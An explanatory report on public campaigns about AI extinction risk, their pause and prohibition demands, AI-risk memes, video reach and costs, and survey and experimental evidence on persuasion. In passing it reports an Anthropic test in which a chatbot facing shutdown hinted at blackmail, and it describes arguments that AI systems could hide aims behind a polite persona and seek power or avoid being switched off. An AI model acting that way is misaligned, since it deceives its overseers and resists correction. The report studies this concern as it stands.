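# Public campaigns about AI extinction risk, and whether attention turns into support for a pause

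## Who is campaigning about AI extinction risk, and what do they ask for?

Since 2023, a growing number of organisations have tried to persuade the public and governments that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humans without control of their future. They publish open letters, books, videos and memes, brief legislators, and march outside company offices. Most of them want governments to halt some part of AI development, but they disagree about which part to halt, for how long, and whether campaigners may break the law to bring this about.

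Campaigners warn of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all mental work.

### Why some researchers fear extinction

Engineers train a frontier AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, and they cannot yet tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in situations unlike its training. Almost any aim would be easier to achieve with more computing power, more money and nobody able to switch the system off, so a system with its own aims could come into conflict with people without any malice. If it also outdid people at planning, persuasion, hacking and research, people would probably lose. Stop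 AI, a protest group in San Francisco, compares this to the way humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. The group also expects the change to come fast, because an AI system better at AI research than the best human experts could design its own stronger successor.

Researchers dispute every link in this argument. Trained systems may not form stable long-term goals, experience with weaker systems may teach engineers how to control stronger ones, and superior intelligence may take longer to turn into physical power than the argument assumes. Estimates of the risk vary widely as a result. PauseAI's *FAQ* gives a range of 2% to 97% among AI safety researchers, with an average of 30%, and a mean of about 14% and a median of 5% among AI researchers in general. PauseAI notes that both groups are self-selected, because people who fear the technology go into safety work and people who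 expect good from it go into building it. The group does not think a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could cause human extinction, but it fears that a later model could.

### What a pause would stop

A pause is a halt to the development of more powerful AI until stated conditions are met. PauseAI's plan would stop the training of the largest general-purpose models, but almost all existing AI systems and most future ones would stay legal.

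PauseAI's (2024) proposal covered any model that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to outperform GPT-4. A treaty would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Inspectors could look for forbidden runs by tracking specialised chips, visiting data centres, monitoring electricity use and encouraging whistleblowers. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The looser wording will take longer to go out of date, since companies had already passed GPT-4, but it doesn't specify which systems the pause would cover.

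Both versions would allow training to resume only if developers know how to build such systems safely and the systems stay under democratic control. PauseAI concedes that the first condition may never be met, because alignment, the problem of getting AI to do reliably what people intend, may have no solution. In that case, the group would never allow the training. The pause has no end date, so it could become permanent, but unlike a permanent ban, it could be lifted if both conditions were met.

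Two milder policies often go by the same name. Safety standards let companies keep developing AI if their systems pass certain tests, while a slowdown lets them continue at a lower speed. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for a form of slowdown. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urges Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That September, Senator Bernie Sanders combined two of the stronger demands, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, in one bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

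### How the campaigns arose

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had more than 30,000 signatories and that the companies had not paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the newspaper that he had not expected them to, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies.

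In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn about the danger. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. People from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. It probably helped that the statement contains no specific demand. The organisers wanted to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry, and some of those colleagues would not have signed a call for a halt.

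That same month, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group took its name from the March letter and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute later became its largest funder.

A second burst of publicity came in the autumn of 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI told its supporters that the coming weeks could be the biggest moment for awareness of the risk since the 2023 letter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superintelligence to end humanity, whoever builds it, and a treaty follows fairly directly from that premise. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a MIRI researcher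 argued that an agreement would have to cover the whole world, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that it might have to last a long time while researchers worked out how to align such systems.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". They include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

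The 2025 statement asks for less than the 2023 letter in one respect, even though "prohibition" sounds harsher than "pause". The letter would have stopped the next generation of models, while the statement would let companies keep improving their systems up to some point short of superintelligence. The statement also names the conditions for lifting the prohibition, which makes it a pause on a narrower target. It is hard to settle in advance where that target begins, because nobody can measure the intelligence of a model that does not exist yet. A regulator can count the operations in a training run, so a working prohibition would probably need a limit on training much like PauseAI's.

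### Who asks for what

PauseAI publicly demands "a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development", resting eventually on a binding international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes, who word the demand this way in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, say openly that the pause is a means to an end. They would back a better means if one appeared, but they think a movement can rally only behind a single clear demand. PauseAI is trying to build a constituency, an organised group of voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember the issue. Its protests serve to show that group's size and seriousness, and it leaves most policy drafting to others.

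PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, also wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI, and trains volunteers to lobby their own representatives for it. It says openly that it expects most of its effect to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss, so that more moderate safety measures become easier to pass. The two organisations fell out in 2026 over how to talk about the people who build AI. When PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, it cited the principle "We do not attack their character". In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some readers called this absurd, arguing that the public cannot hold powerful people to account if it cannot judge their character. Others thought that Elmore's attacks drove away safety researchers inside the companies who might have helped.

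ControlAI works mainly through legislators. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), its staff meet legislators individually, describe the extinction risk "without mincing words", and ask for their support. In Washington, ControlAI is pushing to "globally prohibit" the development of superintelligence. In Britain, it drafted a bill with the same aim, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in parliament, though bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

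Stop AI makes the most far-reaching demands. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, founded it in 2024 after a dispute over civil disobedience; Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out". Stop AI has since removed both men. The group wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently rather than pause it, because it holds that no experiment could ever show that such a system will stay safe forever. It also wants them to destroy existing general-purpose models, starting with any that took more than 10^25 operations to train. It would then lower the limit to 10^12, which a modern laptop can perform in seconds. Its members block the entrances of company offices, and the group says it will never turn violent.

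Stop the AI Race began by asking the chief executive of each company to promise in public to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". It made this demand in marches through San Francisco in March and July 2026. Fortune (2026) summarised the companies' standard objection, which is that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The condition answers this objection because a company would not have to act on its promise until its rivals had made theirs. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, said he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general and came because this demand was specific and could conceivably be met. By September the organiser, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, was also calling on the mayor of San Francisco and the city's board of supervisors to declare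 an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

The broadest coalition has formed around Irreplaceable, the organisation behind a national walkout in October 2026. Its slogan, "Freeze AI Now", deliberately echoes the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. The coalition is concerned about lost jobs, data centres and surveillance as well as extinction, but the organisers give most prominence to warnings from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, for example, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. "Freeze" is the least precise of the demands. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted both a freeze on rapid development and more thoughtful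 regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), and a person could want the regulation without the freeze.

### From a message to a law

All of these groups rely on a chain of effects. Someone sees a message (exposure), begins to worry about the risk (concern), and tells a pollster that governments should pause AI (support). The issue then has to matter enough to influence a vote, compared with issues like prices or immigration (salience), and some people who care have to write to a legislator, donate or march (action). Finally, a government or company changes what it does (policy). The order can vary, since a minister can act on expert advice before the public notices the issue, but a mass campaign needs most of these steps.

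Politicians who agree with campaigners may still not act. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without more public support. da Rui and Fournes argue that a politician who takes on a fast-growing industry suffers politically, and gains nothing in return if her constituents never write to her about AI. Their account appears in an appeal for money to organise such constituents, so it serves their purpose, but the reasoning would apply to most elected politicians.

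ControlAI sees lack of exposure as the main obstacle to political support. Andrea describes an "awareness gap" in which most legislators have never heard the argument, and reports that about half of those whom ControlAI briefs in Britain go on to support its campaign. On that view, more briefings will win more support. PauseAI thinks briefings can achieve only so much without organised voters. Even voter pressure may not be enough in a single country. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concedes that politicians who fully understood the danger might still refuse to slow AI development at home because of the wealth and strategic power it promises, and this is the group's main reason for wanting a treaty.

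## What do AI risk memes do to the people who see them?

A meme is an image, joke or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, mostly online. Memes are among the cheapest publicity a campaign can get, because strangers make and share them for free. Experiments suggest that political memes can make people more interested in an issue, but there is little evidence that they make people more afraid. No published experiment appears to have tested memes about AI risk, so anyone judging their effect has to rely on evidence about memes on other subjects and about AI videos, whose makers count views and costs.

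### What the memes leave out

The best-known AI risk meme shows a shoggoth holding up a small smiling mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from a horror story that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest posted the earliest known version on 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out.

The drawing summarises how companies make chatbots. They first train a model to predict vast amounts of text, so that it can imitate almost any writer. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, until it reliably behaves like a polite assistant. The monster stands for the model after the first stage, and the mask for what the ratings add. Lambert points out in *What's With the Shoggoths?* that the choice of monster is also a warning, because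 Lovecraft's shoggoths began as servants, developed minds of their own and rebelled.

Someone who understands the drawing learns that a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence about what else it might do. That is a fair point, but only one step in the argument for extinction risk. The drawing doesn't show why the system would have aims of its own, or why people would fail to stop it.

The meme also shows viewers something with aims behind the mask, though researchers still debate whether any such thing exists. Lambert recounts an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. One contributor asked in March 2023 whether a language model might be masks all the way down, and another replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a model as learning to simulate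 many characters in its first training, after which further training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?* explains why the answer matters. If something behind the persona drives the model's behaviour, which is the only possibility the meme shows, then training the persona will not make the system safe. If the model is more like an operating system that runs the persona as a program, training the persona might be most of what safety requires.

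The paperclip maximiser is an older meme, from 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The story illustrates how a very intelligent system can pursue a worthless goal, and it explains better than any other meme how an AI could kill everyone without hating anyone.

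The paperclip meme is much worse at explaining how a real system would come to have such a goal. No company would ask for unlimited paperclips, and today's chatbots can recognize that a customer who wants paperclips also wants to stay alive. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that the danger comes from badly worded instructions and that better wording would remove it. Most researchers who fear extinction worry instead that AI systems will develop goals during training without anyone noticing.

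"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Rationalists, an online community devoted to careful reasoning, were using the term by 2009, and it spread widely in 2023. Published estimates range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to at least 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but they often differ in the outcome, period or conditions they cover. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the UK government's AI safety institute, gives 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. Lists usually give 50% for Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the American institute, but that was his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for extinction was about 20%. Hinton's own impression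 is more than 50%, but he gives 10–20% when he takes other people's views into account.

People with a high p(doom) do not necessarily support a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put his as high as 25%, and his company still builds frontier AI.

### Who sees them

One of the main sources of these jokes is an X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. "Notkilleveryoneism" is a mocking synonym for AI safety, meant to make clear that the danger is AI killing everyone. The *AI Safety Memes Wiki*, an index compiled by Victor Li and other volunteers, takes most of its images from this account. In September 2026 the account had about 188,000 followers, including many prominent AI researchers. Its profile gives its plan as "Step 1: make memes. Step 2: ??? Step 3: lower p(doom)". This refers to the cartoon *South Park*, in which gnomes steal underpants and expect to make a profit,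 but have no idea what happens in between. Most awareness campaigns have a similar gap between a viewer's first worry and a change in the law.

An audience of 188,000 is small for politics or entertainment, but it could still be worth having if many of those people build AI or write about it. The shoggoth shows how a joke can spread from insiders to everyone else. TetraspaceWest's first drawing got about 70,000 views. Within months Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, saw it as a sticker on an AI executive's laptop. The executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", and Roose wrote an article about it, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. Lambert's photographs show people still handing out shoggoth stickers at a party during a major AI research conference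 in December 2025.

Campaigners cannot control what a meme ends up supporting, and the shoggoth picture did not always come with the argument about extinction risk. According to Know Your Meme, Musk's caption was just a chatbot's stock phrase about being helpful, informative and objective, and did not mention extinction. Somebody turned the monster into an imaginary girlfriend. Beff Jezos, an account that campaigns for faster AI development, joked that the real shoggoth might be "the doomers we made along the way". In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi used the creature to argue that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older, and so are a familiar kind of monster.

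Most people who watch videos about AI rarely see any about extinction. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total, and used language models to sort them by attitude and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered hostile ones by three to one. Among the hostile videos, existential risk accounted for 8% of views, behind the theft of artists' work (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%) and lost jobs (13%). If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for roughly 2% of all views. Among the videos that embraced AI, the largest category was AI-generated memes and effects, such as dancing animals. So memes probably teach far more people that AI is fun than that it is dangerous.

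The AI risk message that reached the most people in 2026 may have been a serious post rather than a joke. An Anthropic employee's post on X passed 100 million views that September, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), and a colleague added his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The two statements set off days of news coverage. Their jobs probably explain much of the attention, since a warning about AI is more surprising when it comes from someone whose employer builds it.

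### What a view costs, and what it buys

Video makers have published far better figures than meme makers, though mostly about attention. A view means that a video started playing or, on some platforms, only that a post appeared on a screen. Minutes watched are a better measure of exposure because they exclude people who left at once. Neither measure shows whether a viewer became worried or laughed, and some people watch in order to disagree.

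Changing a video's title can greatly increase its views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk called Species, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted at blackmail. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The new title may have brought the argument to millions who would otherwise have missed it, but it did not make the video's reasoning more convincing.

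Who delivers the message matters about as much. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

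The careers charity 80,000 Hours published unusually detailed figures for two documentary-style videos from 2025 in its *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*. The first, about a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, cost about $160,000 including staff time and had 8.9 million views by the end of the year. Viewers watched it for 1.4 million hours, at a cost of 11 cents per hour watched. The second, about Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000, or 39 cents per hour watched, and had 2.7 million views. 80,000 Hours later reported that the videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views respectively.

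Those prices depend heavily on luck. The charity had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. At 50,000, each view would have cost $3.20 instead of 1.8 cents. A donor who reads only about the hits will underestimate what an average video costs per view.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put the whole field on one scale. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, define a "quality-adjusted viewer-minute" as

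views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

The first three terms give minutes watched. "Audience" measures how influential the viewers are, with 1 for an average person. "Fidelity" measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. For example, if a donor wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and likes the message "pause AI" only half as much, a video calling for a pause would score 0.5.

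By this measure, good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same before adjusting for its richer audience. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the channels' figure includes the quality weights. Even without those weights, the two 80,000 Hours videos come to roughly 550 and 150 minutes per dollar, so a successful video beats advertising by a wide margin. Miles's channel comes to only about 32 unadjusted minutes per dollar on their rough figures. They gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because a few people told them that his videos had helped lead to their careers in AI safety.

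The weights are so large that the ranking depends mostly on judgement. One creator replied that the estimate for his short videos was wrong by a factor of ten, and that corrected data raised his score from 18 to 389. He also thought Abramovitch and Chen had credited podcasts with about three times their true watch time, and suspected that some podcasts had bought views through advertising.

A larger problem is that none of these figures measures whether viewers changed their minds. Responding to the estimates, the film-maker Martin Percy noted that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently. 80,000 Hours concedes that it lacks good data on who watches or whether watching changes behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Nobody has the data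 to tell what share of viewers of its first video came to support a pause. Each convert would have cost about $18 if the share was one in a thousand, and about $1,800 if it was one in a hundred thousand.

### What experiments have found

The most informative experiment on memes concerned Swiss politics. *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?* (Zerback, Johann and Haas, 2026) describes an experiment with 584 people aged 18 to 30, recruited two weeks before national votes on tobacco advertising and a company tax. Everyone read a neutral description of the votes. Some participants then saw two memes about one of the votes, some saw the same picture templates with jokes about cats or YouTube advertisements, and the rest saw no memes. One political meme used the "distracted boyfriend" photograph to show the Swiss government neglecting child protection to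 stare at tobacco advertising.

On five-point scales, the political memes raised interest in the issue by 0.35 points and its perceived importance by 0.27, compared with seeing no memes. Each increase is a little under a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary, which is a respectable effect for two memes. Zerback and colleagues then offered participants a choice of four headlines, two of them about the votes. People who had seen the political memes were no more likely to pick the article on the issue in the memes than people who had seen no memes.

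Part of the reason may be that people did not get the joke. Participants felt less able to explain the political memes than the cat memes (3.18 against 3.79 out of five), and those who understood the political memes reported more interest. AI risk memes are probably harder to understand. Most people have seen a politician compared to an unfaithful boyfriend, but understanding the shoggoth meme requires knowing some Lovecraft and something about how companies train chatbots.

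Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk because it too is a large and partly distant danger. *Changing the World One Meme at a Time* (Zhang and Pinto, 2021) found that seeing climate memes made people more willing to engage with the issue online but did not change their perception of the risk. Empathy accounted for the increased willingness. If AI memes work the same way, they would encourage people to post and share without making them more worried. Intending to post takes much less effort than writing to a legislator, and easy actions sometimes replace harder ones.

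For videos, the best evidence comes from a field experiment on American politics. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged randomly chosen groups to follow five video creators from August to December 2024. Some groups got left-leaning creators and others got creators who avoided politics. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' posts. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

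Around election time, people who followed left-leaning creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those who followed non-political ones, partly because the non-political group drifted to the right. In January, the left-leaning group still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones in its giving, by about ten percentage points more than the comparison groups did. Chmel and colleagues found no effect on voter registration, turnout or attendance at protests. They suggest that mobilising people may have been harder than usual in a year when turnout was already very high.

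Creators who rarely discussed politics seem to have changed more minds per political video than those who discussed it constantly, and their followers trusted them more. This supports ControlAI's decision to pay science presenters rather than build up its own channel, and counts against relying on an account that posts only about extinction.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI risk memes. Swiss voters had a vote coming up and heard about it from every side, whereas few people have ever been asked to vote on superintelligence. Many people also have less settled views on AI than on taxes or climate, so a meme could change their views more easily. Experimental subjects who see two memes in one sitting get much less exposure than people who follow an account for years, but those followers chose what they see. The nearest tests on AI risk itself used short explanations. In a pilot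 by Noah Wilson, for instance, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of educational material had increased their concern. An explanation can include steps in the argument that a meme leaves out, so good results for explanations are weak evidence about memes.

### Are the jokes worth making?

The case for memes is partly that they take little effort to make. A joke that takes ten minutes is worth making even if it interests only a handful of people, and a short, memorable image can convey one key point to someone who would never read an essay. Memes may also make it easier to voice a fear that sounds absurd. "What's your p(doom)?" is a light question that lets a serious person give an alarming answer, and journalists and podcasters have now asked it of the heads of most leading AI companies. Those executives might have spoken about the risk anyway, since many had signed the *Statement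 on AI Risk*. Still, making a private fear a routine interview question seems a real help to campaigners, and that effect wouldn't show up in surveys of individual viewers.

Critics reply that the jokes mainly entertain people who already agree. Zerback and colleagues review earlier research in which people's existing attitudes strongly shaped how they received a meme. Many AI researchers follow the account, which suggests that insiders make up a good part of its audience. The memes may also put outsiders off. When LessWrong users discussed one campaigner's memes, a commenter's first impression was that they mostly made people cringe and turned them against the ideas.

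In July 2026, the organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us, a Berkeley bootcamp partly funded by MIRI, tried to avoid this problem. They housed nearly 60 content creators for a month on condition that each posted a short video every day, on any subject. They hoped that creators with followings in fashion or comedy would come to care about AI risk and mention it in their own way. One participant with 1.3 million followers, who had mostly posted about hair, make-up and clothes, started posting about AI security.

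Most of the others did not go viral, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, and the most successful one about AI, with more than 6 million views, debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. CJ the X, a video essayist and one of the programme's mentors, suspected that the programme could reach only people who already agreed with its founders, because it offered no moral argument that would connect with the anger most people feel about AI. An opera singer who took part told Transformer that her friends feel an "automatic ick" when AI comes up.

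On this evidence, memes are a reasonable way for a volunteer to spend an evening, but a campaign shouldn't base its strategy on them. They seem best at keeping attention on the subject among people who already half know the argument, some of whom work at AI companies or newspapers and can explain it plainly to a much larger audience. It is unclear whether memes affect people who don't know the argument, but a study to find out would cost little. A researcher could show randomly chosen people either a week of posts from AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a week of unrelated jokes, or nothing, then ask a month later how worried they are about AI and whether they can explain why.

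## Does hearing the case for extinction risk make people more worried?

Hearing the case for extinction risk usually makes people more worried, at least for the next few minutes. People who just read or watched a short version of it tend to rate the danger higher than they did before, and higher than people who saw no such message. The increase looks large in some surveys that question the same people before and after, but modest in the biggest experiments with a comparison group. Support for regulation or a pause often rises too, though worry and support don't always rise together. Researchers have barely tested how long these effects last.

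### Surveys before and after a message

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, ran some of the earliest studies. In the first, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each group of 50 saw one news article or video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning. Before and after seeing it, participants listed events that could cause human extinction within a century. According to the group's *Paper Summary* (2023), AI moved up the list, or onto it, for an average of 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction in that time rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

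The share of people who moved AI up their list can overstate the effect, because Georgiadis counted anyone who moved AI down as showing no effect. If people had answered a little differently the second time for no particular reason, some of them would still have counted as more aware. Someone who has just read that AI could end humanity will also naturally remember it when listing such threats. The average estimate is more informative because decreases offset increases.

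In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question that measured concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. An item from *The Economist* and a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised it most, and a Fox News video raised it least. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. That may be right, but the items also differed in content. The Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI.

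These early results date from when far fewer people had heard the argument. The participants were also unusual. A commenter on the *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's members are fairly liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Noah Wilson's pilot, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, was even simpler. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked whether reading it had changed their views. This pilot produced the figure of 79% reporting more concern, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson did not ask participants how worried they had been beforehand. The answer options included one for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned", which could suggest to them that an increase is the normal response. Twenty of the 100 were his friends and family.

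Wilson's comparison of the four texts is more trustworthy because he assigned the texts to readers at random. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), while the other three texts scored between 1.24 and 1.52. But with only about 25 readers per text, chance could easily have produced the gap.

The most recent of these surveys took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

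On average, these people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one band, because people chose between seven broad bands. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same band both times. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority was already 93% before the event and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

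People who said they knew little about the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard "a little" about the argument before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have changed more because they had more to learn, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who has just changed their mind may decide that they hadn't known much before.

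### Why the raw change is too large

Study participants can often guess what the researcher hopes to find. When a question about extinction follows a message about extinction, some people will give a higher answer out of politeness, or because it seems to be the answer a careful reader would give. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. They calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their answers than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This makes luck a very poor explanation for the rise, but it doesn't rule out politeness, which would also lead people to raise their answers.

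Asking people to report their own change, as Wilson did, makes this worse. They have to remember what they thought before, compare it with what they think now, and tell the person who gave them the text whether it worked. After reading something alarming, people can easily say they are "slightly more concerned" even if they would have given the same rating an hour earlier.

Self-selected audiences also distort the results. Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most voters, so their reaction is a poor guide to the public's. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results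 from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive it was.

A control group solves part of the problem. Imagine 200 people who rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10 and average 5.0. A researcher picks 100 of them at random to read an article about extinction, gives the other 100 an article about gardening, and then asks everyone again. The extinction readers now average 6.5. The gardening readers average 5.4, because answering questions about AI and extinction made some of them think about it. The raw change among the extinction readers is 1.5 points, but the effect of their article is

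(6.5 − 5.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 1.1 points.

Without the gardening group, the researcher would have overstated the effect by more than a third.

Even 1.1 might be too high. People who read about extinction can guess the study's purpose more easily than people who read about gardening, so the comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of politeness. A researcher could reduce that problem by asking again weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated, or by watching whether people do something that takes time or money.

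### What experiments with a control group find

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and some British, for three experiments between February and June 2024. They balanced the samples for political ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the control group saw none.

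The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to roughly one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which could be chance once we allow for how many things Hoes and Gilardi tested.

These effects are about 3% to 7% of the scale's length, compared with 7% to 15% for concern in the Observatory's 2023 surveys. The lack of a control group in those surveys probably explains some of the gap, but five headlines are also less exposure than a whole article or interview. The questions differed too. Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI might cause, and a person can think a disaster is possible without worrying about it much.

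Longer articles seem to have more effect. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an early experiment for a master's degree at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and a third moved from fear to hope. The first raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated extinction risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

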